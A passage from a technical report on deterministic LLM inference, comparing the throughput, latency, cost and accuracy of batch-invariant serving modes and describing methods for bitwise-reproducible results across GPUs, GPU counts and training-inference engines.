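| Aug. 2026 | Zhao and colleagues | vLLM 0.25.0, three large models | throughput | vLLM's mode up to 3.85 (74% fewer tokens per second) |
| Sept. 2026 | Qin and colleagues | vLLM 0.28.0, Llama and Gemma models, one H200, 4 requests | decoding throughput | Vosti 0.31 to 0.74 of vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
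| Nov. 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 2026 SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 SXM, 12 to 18 requests per second | median latency | SGLang's mode 1.39 to 1.49, DETENT 1.04 to 1.05 |
| Nov. 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 2026 SGLang and vLLM 0.26.0, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s, light to full load | median latency per output token | SGLang's mode 1.59 to 6.34, vLLM's mode 2.83 to 10.3, DETENT 1.01 to 1.22 |

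DETENT's average in the last row was 1.08 to 1.11, depending on the model and engine.

LMSYS describes the Thinking Machines Lab result as a 61.5% slowdown, which applies to the version with an improved attention kernel. The lab's first working version took more than twice as long as standard vLLM.

The 34.35% average slowdown that LMSYS reports for SGLang covers only two of the three attention kernels it tested. The third, written in Triton, was 45% to 55% slower in deterministic mode, and including it raises the average to 39%. LMSYS also compared each kernel's deterministic mode only with the same kernel's normal mode. An operator who picked the fastest kernel for each mode would have seen a slowdown of 36% to 46%, depending on the length of the prompts and answers.

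### Time, throughput and latency

A mode that takes 34% more time has about 25% less throughput, not 34% less, because the server produces 1/1.34, or about 75%, as many tokens per second. Conversely, a 36% loss of throughput means that a job takes 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as long. Measured as lost throughput, the SGLang results are fairly close, with losses of 20% to 32% in September 2025 and 24% to 36% in January 2026.

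Latency can rise much more than throughput falls, because it includes the time a request waits for others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a request spends at a server is

1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

The same loss of capacity slows responses more when a server is busier. Suppose a server can handle 30 requests per second and a deterministic mode cuts this by 36%, to 19.2. If 12 requests arrive per second, the average response time rises from about 56 to 139 milliseconds, a factor of 2.5. If 18 arrive per second, it rises from about 83 to 833 milliseconds, a factor of ten.

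Real servers batch their requests and don't follow this formula exactly, but *LLM-42* reports the same pattern. At 12 requests per second, SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median latency from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests per second, it raised the median from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds and the 99th percentile from 17.4 to 71.1 seconds.

Xin and colleagues found the largest latency gaps between DETENT and the built-in modes, up to 9.2 times, in tests where requests arrived faster than the server could finish them. In such tests the queue keeps growing, so the measured latency depends mainly on when the test ends. The researchers therefore also tested each system at 67% to 100% of its own maximum throughput. In the two cases they describe, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long per token as DETENT, so queueing explains much of the gap but not all of it.

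### Why else the figures disagree

Deterministic serving software has improved quickly. SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in a newer version as in the one LLM-42 was built on. Xin and colleagues discovered this after moving LLM-42 to the newer version. They had planned to check that it performed as well as the original relative to SGLang's deterministic mode, but the check failed by 44% because that mode had become faster. Measured directly, the moved version's throughput was within 2% of the original's.

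The gap between SGLang's two modes has narrowed too. For chat requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the deterministic mode had 36% less throughput than the standard one in January 2026. The ratios that Xin and colleagues report for November imply a loss of about 17%, or 14% for long scientific papers. In September 2025, LMSYS had set a goal of reducing the slowdown to under 20%, and this is roughly that level. (The January test used the PCIe version of the H100 and the November test the faster SXM version, so the comparison isn't exact.)

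CUDA graphs, the recorded kernel sequences described earlier, accounted for much of the early speedup in deterministic serving. With 16 requests to Qwen3-8B on an H100, they raised the throughput of SGLang's deterministic mode from about 440 to 1,250 tokens per second. A prototype without them can therefore make deterministic serving look much slower than it needs to be.

vLLM's mode has been slower than SGLang's. Qin and colleagues point to the matrix multiplications, for which SGLang uses DeepSeek's DeepGEMM library and vLLM's mode used kernels written in Triton. But vLLM's mode is changing as well. In version 0.26.0, which Xin and colleagues tested, it turned off the engine's own fast all-reduce. According to vLLM's documentation from November 2026, the mode now keeps that all-reduce on with a fixed order of additions. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, it also adapts the tile sizes of many matrix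 multiplications to the batch. The table's figures for vLLM may already be too high for the current version.

Larger models seem to lose more throughput, though the number of GPUs may matter more than model size, because a model on several GPUs also needs a deterministic all-reduce. Based on the ratios in Xin and colleagues' paper, in a test of seeded sampling with 1,024-token answers, SGLang's deterministic mode kept about 80% of standard throughput for Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU, but only about 65% for Llama-3.1-70B and 66% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on four GPUs. DETENT kept 92%, 87% and 84% for the same three models, respectively.

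Batch-invariant matrix kernels lose the most speed on small batches, which helps explain why throughput fell by more than half in the test with eleven requests. CoRun also loses speed on small batches, because of its padding. In Zhao and colleagues' test of 300 requests with very uneven lengths, standard vLLM finished decoding in 37 seconds and the batch-invariant mode took 124. Once CoRun had processed the prompts, it reached 83% of the standard engine's peak decoding speed. Its lead over the batch-invariant mode was smallest on this workload because one long answer kept running at the end with almost every row in the batch empty.

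Standard mode isn't always the fastest. CoRun was faster than standard vLLM when serving DeepSeek-V3 with 4,096-token prompts and 128-token answers. The standard scheduler often mixed prompt processing with decoding, and this model's attention kernel can't use a CUDA graph on a mixed batch.

Nearly all the comparisons come from people who built one of the systems. *LLM-42* reports that its system beats SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight throughput tests, even when every request is deterministic, and is 6% slower in the eighth. Zhao and colleagues, who built CoRun, found that LLM-42 was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request was deterministic. Xin and colleagues, who built DETENT, found that LLM-42's median latency was 3.9 to 5.1 times DETENT's when all requests were deterministic, and 15% to 20% higher when only 2% were.

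As a fairness check, Xin and colleagues put DETENT's matrix and all-reduce kernels into the standard engine. These made it 0.6% to 2.8% slower, so DETENT's good results don't come from faster kernels. However, they tuned DETENT for each workload and ran the built-in modes as shipped. Without tuning, DETENT took up to 3.3 times as long on the worst workload. An operator who doesn't tune it, or whose traffic changes, shouldn't expect the headline result of 8% to 11%.

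### What a million tokens cost

The cost of producing a million tokens on one GPU is

price per hour × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour and 1,000 tokens per second, this comes to $0.83. The next table applies the measured ratios to that figure:

| Case | Relative to standard | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mode | | $0.83 |
| LLM-42, one request in eleven deterministic, Jan. 2026 | 911/931 of the throughput | $0.85 |
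| DETENT, Llama-3.1-8B, chat requests, Nov. 2026 | 96% of the throughput | $0.86 |
| SGLang's mode, same test, Nov. 2026 | 83% of the throughput | $1.00 |
| SGLang's mode, average, Sept. 2025 | 1.34 times the time | $1.12 |
| SGLang's mode, Llama-3.1-8B, chat requests, Jan. 2026 | 64% of the throughput | $1.30 |
| SGLang's mode, eleven requests, Jan. 2026 | 415/931 of the throughput | $1.87 |
| vLLM's mode, worst case, Aug. 2026 | 26% of the throughput | $3.21 |

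Only the differences between rows mean anything here, because a large model costs far more per token than a small one in any mode.

The number of extra GPUs an operator needs depends on the lost throughput rather than the added latency. In the January test, median latency at 18 requests per second rose by a factor of 3.73, but throughput fell by about 36%, so about 1.56 times as many GPUs would restore the original capacity and bring latency most of the way back to its original level. If a server is idle half the time, a deterministic mode may cost no extra money, because the spare capacity absorbs the loss, though users wait a little longer.

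Whether the extra cost matters depends on the size of the job. A test run that generates ten million tokens costs $8.33 in standard mode and $18.70 in deterministic mode at the rate for eleven requests, and few engineers would give up exact repetition to save about ten dollars. A service that generates a trillion tokens a month would pay $1.12 million a month instead of $0.83 million at SGLang's 2025 average.

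Such a service could also run separate servers for the requests that need determinism. If those requests make up 10% of the traffic and cost $1.30 per million tokens, while the rest cost $0.83, the average cost is 0.9 × $0.83 + 0.1 × $1.30, or $0.88. That is close to the cost of LLM-42, and using separate servers requires no new software. It works only if both groups of servers have enough traffic to fill their batches, so it suits a large provider better than a company with one GPU.

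Tuning DETENT adds little cost. With a limit of five minutes per type of operation, tuning for one workload took at most 1,148 seconds on four GPUs, or less than $4 at the same price.

### Accuracy

A deterministic mode only changes the order in which the engine rounds, so there is little reason to expect worse answers. Long sums can lose slightly more precision when the kernel doesn't split them into blocks. But the kernels keep running totals in 32-bit numbers, so this loss is tiny compared with the loss from rounding to 16 bits, which every mode does.

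Xin and colleagues checked this in the GSM8K test described earlier. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the difference in percentage points between DETENT and SGLang's deterministic mode, with its 95% interval. Standard mode has two scores in some rows because its answers differed between running 64 requests at a time and running all of them at once.

| Model and load | Standard | SGLang's mode | DETENT | Difference |
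|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 at a time | 93.71 | 93.63 | 93.48 | −0.15 (−0.92 to +0.66) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 64 or all | 93.93, 94.01 | 93.63 | 94.16 | +0.53 (−0.15 to +1.02) |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 8 at a time | 94.69 | 94.69 | 94.77 | +0.08 (−0.39 to +0.50) |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 64 or all | 94.92, 94.62 | 94.69 | 94.84 | +0.15 (−0.36 to +0.57) |

The two deterministic systems differ by at most 0.53 points, or seven problems, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Standard mode's scores are in the same range. A repeat on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the benchmark with 1,209 problems, gave similar results.

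The test can't rule out a loss of a few tenths of a point. GSM8K is also easy for these models and has short answers, so it provides little evidence about long reasoning on hard problems, where a single greedy run is unreliable in any mode.

### Greedy decoding and variety

Objections to deterministic inference are often about greedy decoding, which is a separate choice. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue that insisting on one answer per prompt hides a model's uncertainty. *LLM-42* cites that work when it describes determinism as undesirable or even harmful for some requests, and adds that creative tasks benefit from randomness. Partly for this reason, it uses a flag to control determinism for each request.

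Greedy decoding gives only one answer to a prompt, so a user can't ask for alternatives or pick the best of several. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of random attempts. Ten independent samples will include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, but ten greedy runs on a deterministic engine will all give the same answer, right or wrong. Greedy decoding can also get stuck in a loop. After a model has written the same sentence twice, a third repetition may be the most likely continuation, and greedy decoding can't choose anything else.

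A deterministic engine that samples with seeds avoids these problems. SGLang's documentation gives the example of sending the same request for a joke at temperature 0.8 with seeds 42 to 46. The five answers can all differ, but repeating the request with the same seed returns the same answer. Across many seeds, the engine draws from the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, so users lose no variety and the model is no more likely to loop.

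Careless seed settings can still remove variety from the answers. SGLang's default seed is 42, so everyone who asks for a joke in the same words without setting a seed gets the same joke. A public service would have to give each request a new seed and store it in case someone needs to reproduce the answer. Programs that retry failed requests also need care, because a deterministic engine will repeat a greedy request's failure every time, while a standard engine sometimes produces a different answer. Changing the seed doesn't help at temperature 0, so the program has to raise the temperature or change the prompt.

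### Features that stop working

The slowdown figures usually compare deterministic and nondeterministic modes with the same features turned on, so they leave out the further slowdown from losing features that the deterministic mode can't use.

The prefix cache is probably the most valuable of these. In SGLang's deterministic mode, it works with the FlashAttention-3 and Triton attention kernels but not with FlashInfer, according to documentation from May 2026. LMSYS turned the cache off in both deterministic and normal modes for its 2025 timings, so the 34% average slowdown it reported doesn't include the effect of losing the cache. LLM-42 can't reuse cached text between turns.

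A test by Qin and colleagues shows how much work the cache saves. Each session began with a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, half of it already cached, and continued for five more turns. Every turn added 256 tokens of input and produced 768 tokens of output. With the cache, the engine has to process about 9,500 prompt tokens per session, compared with about 114,000, or twelve times as many, if it would reprocess the whole conversation at every turn.

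Operators may also have to give up speculative decoding, a common speed-up. LLM-42's prototype doesn't support it, and it is still on vLLM's developers' wish list, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*. That list also includes prefix caching and NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit number format. (The list may be out of date on prefix caching, since vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed Qin and colleagues' cache tests on Llama3.1-8B.) An operator who can't use a 4-bit format needs more memory for the same model, and perhaps more GPUs.

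Support also depends on the hardware. According to an earlier version of vLLM's documentation, the mode required an H100 or a newer NVIDIA GPU. By November 2026, it also ran on NVIDIA GPUs as old as the A100, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel chips. On Huawei's Ascend chips, vLLM lists limitations on chunked prefill, prefix caching and interrupting unfinished requests, and its example turns off the first two.

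SGLang's deterministic mode has also grown to cover more setups. In September 2025, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models and was deterministic on at most two GPUs. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues ran it on a mixture-of-experts model across four GPUs.

### Maintenance

*LLM-42* argues that the engineering work is as much of an obstacle as the lost speed. A batch-invariant engine needs a second set of kernels, which engineers have to rewrite and retune for each new type of GPU or model. The paper suggests that this may be why operators use deterministic modes mostly for debugging. LMSYS had already recommended its own mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility in 2025.

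Every feature that adds numbers needs its own deterministic version. LoRA, for example, customizes a model by adding small extra matrices to its weights. In batch-invariant mode, one of vLLM's LoRA kernels splits its sum into eight fixed pieces and adds them in a set order, instead of using atomic additions. The mode's all-reduce isn't yet batch-invariant for data whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, because the engine might switch methods for such data as the batch grows.

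Each new model needs its own testing. As of November 2026, vLLM's developers had confirmed batch invariance on about 20 model families and said in the documentation that others might work. For one Granite model with local attention, they skipped the test that compares decoding with prompt processing, because the layers keep different windows of earlier tokens. Qin and colleagues found most of their mismatches on Gemma3-4B, which also uses local attention.

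Faults are hard to trace because they can depend on timing, hardware or the batch. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM speculative-decoding test that failed intermittently on L4 GPUs. The developers considered both a scheduler bug and a failure of batch invariance as possible causes. The test was supposed to check the arithmetic, but one maintainer could no longer reproduce the failure after turning off part of the scheduler.

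Strict systems can also reduce availability. DETENT checks that its fixed settings are valid for each new combination of inputs, and if they aren't, the engine stops with an error. A standard engine would switch to another kernel and keep serving. Stopping is right for an operator who has promised exact repetition, but an unusual request can then interrupt the service.

An operator who wants to reproduce last year's answers has to keep last year's engine, kernels and settings, and so gives up later improvements in speed. The newer version of SGLang, for example, runs its deterministic mode 1.76 times as fast as the old one, but may well round differently. Operators can keep the old software for occasional checks and serve new requests on the current version, but then they have to maintain both.

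## Getting the same bits on different hardware

An operator who keeps the same engine, kernels and settings may still get different answers after moving to a newer GPU. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions on one type of machine. On another type, the software may add in a different order, and the chip may round differently even if the order is the same.

### What changes from one GPU to another

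A kernel that is fast on one GPU can be slow on another, so libraries and tuning programs choose kernels separately for each. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search for the fastest kernel on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The same configuration was fastest on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. They also tried a common rule that splits each sum into a number of pieces suited to the GPU's processor count. For one layer, the rule gave 2 pieces on the A100 (108 processors), 8 on the L40S (142) and 16 on the H100 (114).

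NVIDIA doesn't fully disclose the order in which its cuBLAS library adds numbers. Yang, Deng and colleagues worked out the order by experiment in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Their kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on the H100 and on two newer GPUs, the GB200 and GB300, except in cases affected by a bug they found in the library.

Two chips can add numbers in the same order and still produce different bits if their matrix units differ. These units (tensor cores on NVIDIA's chips) don't follow the IEEE 754 standard, as ordinary additions do. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026), which covers three generations of AMD chips, lists differences in how many digits the units keep, when and how they round, and how they treat numbers very close to zero. Manufacturers don't document these details, and no software setting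 can make the units agree. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports the same problem across NVIDIA's generations and models the V100, A100, H100 and B200.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's units to find out how they add. To add 16 products of FP16 numbers to a running total, the A100 adds the first eight in one step and the other eight in a second, while the H100 adds all 16 in one step. In each step, the unit lines the numbers up with the largest one and cuts off any low digits that don't fit, keeping 24 bits on the A100 and 25 on the H100.

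This can change a result completely. Let the running total be 0, the first product 2³⁰, the second −2³⁰, the ninth 1 and the rest 0:

- On the A100, the two large products cancel in the first step. The second step adds the 1, so the result is 1.
- On the H100, the 1 is in the same step as the large products. With 25 bits, a number as large as 2³⁰ has no room for anything below 64, so the unit cuts off the 1 and the result is 0.

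All of this happens inside a single instruction, so a programmer can't change the order. Badash and colleagues found that the L40S's generation adds the same way as the A100's. Cooper and colleagues got results consistent with this when they ran identical kernels on nine matrix shapes in TF32, a reduced-precision format for matrix units. The A100 and L40S agreed on all nine shapes, and the H100 differed from both on all nine.

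Compilers and other software add further differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe several that they had to remove to train a small language model whose every training step others can recompute on their own machines. Compilers for different chips differ in when they fuse a multiplication with an addition, which changes the rounding. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on each platform. Yang and colleagues point out that a driver update can also change the results, because the driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads.

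Using the same number format doesn't guarantee the same results either. Recent NVIDIA and AMD GPUs both support MXFP4, a 4-bit format with a public specification, but according to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the specification leaves the precision, rounding and order of the additions to the manufacturer.

### Doing without the matrix units

Cooper and colleagues' September 2026 test shows how often these differences change greedy answers. It ran identical software, including vLLM 0.8, on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The table gives the share of problems for which the BF16 text differed between at least two of the GPUs.

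| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.9% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.6% | 79.6% | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8% | 83.6% | 100% | 99.5% |

The answers first differed early, after 65 to 208 tokens on average. Batching may explain some of the differences, since it also changed some answers on a single GPU. But on AIME, the DeepSeek and Qwen models repeated every answer exactly on the same GPU, and every answer differed between GPU types.

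Their remedy, ReproFuse, runs the model's linear layers (its large matrix multiplications) on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow the IEEE standard, instead of its matrix units. Like Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast, it stores weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. But it converts the weights inside the kernel, just before multiplying, so the GPU reads half as much data. It also chooses the tile sizes and how many pieces to split each sum into based only on the matrices' shapes, and adds the pieces in a fixed order. LayerCast leaves these choices to NVIDIA's library.

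In a direct test of seven matrix multiplications, ReproFuse always gave identical bits on all three GPUs, while LayerCast's method never did. In the full benchmarks, ReproFuse eliminated differences in the text for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining one, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the text differed on a single problem, where two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100 but not on the other GPUs. The final answer to that problem was the same on all three.

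Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention kernel in the model's first layer. ReproFuse doesn't control attention, normalization or sampling, and vLLM chooses different kernels for some of these on the H100. As a result, the logits were bitwise identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and L40S, but at only 9.6% when the comparison included the H100. ReproFuse is therefore suitable for comparing texts, but not yet for comparing logits.

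ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. It is still slower than computing with the matrix units, which it doesn't use. The same kernels ran a median of 2.4 times as fast for decoding and 5.6 times as fast for processing prompts in TF32, which does use them. Ordinary serving in BF16 also uses the matrix units, so an operator who switches to ReproFuse should expect a large slowdown on long prompts. There is also much less reason to buy an H100 if its matrix units go unused. In one decoding test with 32 requests, the cheaper L40S was faster than the H100 on four of five layers.

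All these tests used a single GPU and models of at most 8 billion parameters. ReproFuse is batch-invariant only up to 64 rows, where it switches to another configuration. Cooper and colleagues leave chips from other manufacturers as an open problem.

### Changing the number of GPUs

Even with identical GPUs, the answer can depend on how many of them share the model. Operators often change this number to improve speed.

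Tensor parallelism divides a model's matrix multiplications in two ways. In some multiplications, each GPU computes different outputs. Each output is still one complete sum on one GPU, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect it. In others, such as the last multiplication in each attention block, each GPU computes part of every sum. The GPUs then add their partial sums, and the number of GPUs determines where each sum is split.

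Suppose one output is the sum of 256 and seven ones, and the GPUs round to BF16 after every addition. In the standard method, each GPU adds its share from left to right:

| GPUs | Partial sums, standard method | Total | Partial sums, fixed tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 262 | 262 |
| 2 | 256, 4 | 260 | 258, 4 | 262 |
| 4 | 256, 2, 2, 2 | 262 | 256, 2, 2, 2 | 262 |

With one GPU, the standard method loses every 1, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. With two, the second GPU adds four of the ones together first, and their sum is large enough to change the total when it is added to 256.

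The fixed tree comes from Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. It always adds the eight numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on:

((256 + 1) + (1 + 1)) + ((1 + 1) + (1 + 1)) = (256 + 2) + (2 + 2) = 258 + 4 = 262

One GPU does all of this itself. With two GPUs, each sums one half and they add the two results. With four, each adds one pair, and the GPUs then combine the sums in the same order as before. In general, if the number of GPUs is a power of two, each gets a complete branch of the tree, so dividing the work doesn't change how the additions are grouped.

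In the real BF16 kernel, each "number" at the bottom of the tree is the total of 256 products. The count of these totals isn't always a power of two. A sum of 6,144 products, as in one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, has 24 totals. The kernel can first add them in threes, which leaves eight sums for the tree.

Zhang and colleagues combined the tree with batch-invariant kernels and tested four models. For Qwen3-8B, they used 12 set-ups, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes, and sampled with a fixed seed. On AIME problems, the standard engine gave 12 different answers per problem, one for each set-up. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87. Adding the tree gave a single answer for every problem, and the token probabilities they compared matched exactly. They got the same result on a second type of GPU, but a fixed tree doesn't make two types of GPU give identical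 results if their matrix units differ.

With Qwen3-8B on four H20 GPUs and 64 requests per batch, the complete system took 22% to 63% longer than standard BF16. The batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10% to 33% and the tree for another 5% to 30%. The tree's matrix kernel ran at about 63% of cuBLAS's speed, partly because it has to store unfinished branches. Zhang and colleagues had done little to optimize it. In their repeatability tests, they turned off CUDA graphs and prefix caching. They also ran the largest model one request at a time on two L40S GPUs, because vLLM splits long prompts into chunks, which could still change the results.

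### Sums that come out the same in any order

The fixed tree gives 262 every time, but the exact total is 263, which BF16 rounds to 264. Keeping every digit until the end gives 264 on any chip, however the additions are ordered or grouped, as long as every chip rounds the final result the same way.

Keeping every digit can take a very long running total. A program can avoid this by cutting the numbers into slices and adding each slice exactly, as *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) explains. To add 523.4, 61.27 and 8.915, for example, it could first add the whole-number parts, 523 + 61 + 8 = 592, and then the next two digits, 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.91 = 1.58, for a total of 593.58. This drops the last 0.005, but the total is the same in any order because neither slice needed rounding.

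James Demmel and Hong Diep Nguyen published a method of this kind in 2013. *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments* (2020) reports that their method took about 20% longer than Intel's standard routine on 1,024 processors, but was 3.4 times slower on 32. *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs* (2018) describes a routine for databases that was at most 25% slower than ordinary addition when it added at least 512 numbers at a time.

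These figures are for adding lists of numbers, where the computer spends much of its time moving data and can do some of the extra arithmetic while it waits. A matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so extra arithmetic slows it down much more. Rhyner and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 16 times for exact matrix multiplication with ExBLAS, an earlier library.

Their system, CertiSum (November 2026), avoids most of that work by checking whether the GPU's fast result is already exact. An MXFP4 number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, times a power of two that it shares with 31 neighbors. If all the shared factors are the same, every number is half that factor times a whole number from −12 to 12. A product of two such numbers is at most 144 units, and 4,096 products add up to at most 589,824. FP32 can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, so no partial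 sum needs rounding, whatever order the products are added in.

If the shared factors vary, the totals in these units can be much larger. CertiSum therefore calculates an upper limit for each output, such as the sum of the sizes in one row times the largest size in the other. If the limit is below 2²⁴ and the numbers are within FP32's range, CertiSum keeps the fast result. Otherwise it tries tighter limits, and if those fail too, it recomputes the output exactly. In 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B-Base, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of outputs. For attention and some multiplications specific to training, CertiSum skips the check and uses exact kernels.

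Rhyner and colleagues trained the model for those 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and on NVIDIA's GB200. With CertiSum, every loss and the final state of the model matched bit for bit. With the manufacturers' own MXFP4 kernels, the losses differed from the first step, by a median of 0.75% on web text. In a smaller inference test on the MI350X, the 64-token answers to 32 questions stayed the same with CertiSum whether the questions ran singly or in batches of four, on one GPU or four. With a deterministic BF16 version, three answers changed when the batch size changed, and seven changed when the number of GPUs changed too.

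With larger inputs on the MI350X, CertiSum made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in similar MXFP4 training without exact sums, but they were still at least as fast as in ordinary BF16 training. With smaller inputs, steps took up to 77.3% longer than in the similar MXFP4 training. Rhyner and colleagues didn't time CertiSum as a serving engine. It also depends on a number format with very few digits, and they expect its check to fail more often with 8-bit numbers.

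### Integer arithmetic

Using whole numbers avoids the problem more simply, because a computer adds them without rounding as long as the total fits. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so 4,096 such products add up to at most 67 million, well below the limit of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit integer.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used 8-bit integers for most of the matrix arithmetic in OPEN-1B. For the rest, which still needs floating-point numbers, their library fixes the order of additions, forbids fused operations and turns the tiniest numbers into zero on every chip, as Apple's GPUs do. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so every chip gets the same numbers. With these rules, people can repeat any training step bit for bit on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors.

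In September 2026, Gensyn's version processed 42,100 tokens per second on eight H100s, 6.8 times slower than standard PyTorch in BF16, which processed 288,000. The gap narrowed to 5.2 times on 48 H100s, mainly because slow connections between the machines limited PyTorch's speed more. Reproducible BF16 was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on eight GPUs.

The integers also made the model somewhat worse. After 400 billion tokens of training, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the BF16 version, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. All these figures are for training, and those for serving may be lower or higher.

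### Imitating a GPU on another processor

Another approach is to leave the server unchanged and reproduce its arithmetic on other hardware. Hawkeye, by Badash and colleagues, copies the steps of NVIDIA's matrix units on an ordinary processor, including how they cut off digits. Its results matched the real hardware's on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

Imitation adds nothing to the cost of serving, but it makes checking extremely slow. Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, depending on the format and the GPU it imitated. An H100 running at the 527 trillion operations per second mentioned earlier would need about a quarter of a millisecond. At Hawkeye's speed, the matrix arithmetic for one token from a model with 8 billion parameters would take about six seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take more than an hour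 and a half. But Badash and colleagues didn't optimize the program, and a checker may only need to test a few tokens.

Hawkeye also covers only matrix multiplication. Checking a real server would require knowing the order in which the library combines the small blocks, which Yang and colleagues worked out for cuBLAS, and emulating attention and the other operations. Cankaya's program, described earlier, goes further and reproduces whole layers.

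### Hardware errors

All these methods assume that the chip works as designed. A defective processor occasionally returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google engineers reported in 2021 finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training, on up to 16,384 H100s, to silent data corruption.

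Meta's figure works out to roughly one interruption per 400 years of running one GPU. At that rate, a server with four GPUs would have one such error about every century, and an operator with 100,000 GPUs would have one every day or two. Meta counted only the errors it noticed, so the true rate could be higher. The errors are also unevenly spread, because most chips work properly and a defective one may fail repeatedly.

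No kernel or proof about software can rule out such an error, so a promise of identical bits holds with very high probability, not certainty. If two machines that should agree give different results, running the calculation on a third can help identify the faulty one.

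## What exact repetition is useful for: training, auditing and testing

Few people who chat with a model need the same answer twice. Exact repetition matters more to people who train models, check what a provider has run, or test software. A cheaper method can often do the same job.

### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and a trainer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers normally use separate programs for writing answers and for training. An inference engine such as vLLM writes the answers because it generates text quickly. A training engine such as Megatron then reads the answers, computes the probability of every token and updates the weights. The inference engine uses the new weights in the next round.

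The two engines have the same weights but usually compute slightly different probabilities. The inference engine generates tokens one at a time, while the trainer processes the whole answer at once. They typically run completely different kernels, according to a vLLM blog post (2025). *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. With greedy decoding, the inference engine produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "states", the trainer would have produced a colon and a line break, which it gave a probability of 56%.

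Training is on-policy if the model learns from answers drawn from its own probabilities. (A "policy" is the model seen as a chooser of tokens.) If another engine's probabilities produced the answers, training is off-policy, because the data come from a slightly different model. The importance ratio measures the difference for one answer y to a prompt x:

ρ = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here ρ is π/μ, where π is the probability the trainer gives an answer and μ is the probability the inference engine gives it. If π is 0.30 and μ is 0.25, ρ is 1.2. The answer appears too rarely in the data, so the trainer should count it 1.2 times. For a long answer, ρ is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, ρ is about 2.7.

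The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference over all possible answers:

KL(μ ‖ π) = Σ_y μ(y | x) × log(μ(y | x) / π(y | x))

The KL divergence is the average of log(μ/π) over the answers that the engine writes, and it is zero only if the two engines give every answer the same probability. There are too many possible answers to add up, so engineers estimate it from sampled tokens. The simplest estimate averages −log r, where r is the token's ratio π/μ. In a small sample, differences in opposite directions can cancel. For example, the logs of 1.2 and 1/1.2 average to zero. Another estimate averages (r − 1) − log r, which is never negative, so the differences can't cancel.

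Training can also become off-policy because the trainer often makes several updates from one batch of answers, so the weights change after the engine has written them. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects:

π_new / μ_old = (π_new / π_old) × (π_old / μ_old)

The update ratio, π_new/π_old, measures how much training has changed the model. Common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO already limit its effect by clipping it. The mismatch ratio, π_old/μ_old, compares the probabilities the two engines compute with the same weights. Bitwise identical probabilities make the mismatch ratio exactly 1 but don't change the update ratio.

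### Can such small differences ruin a training run?

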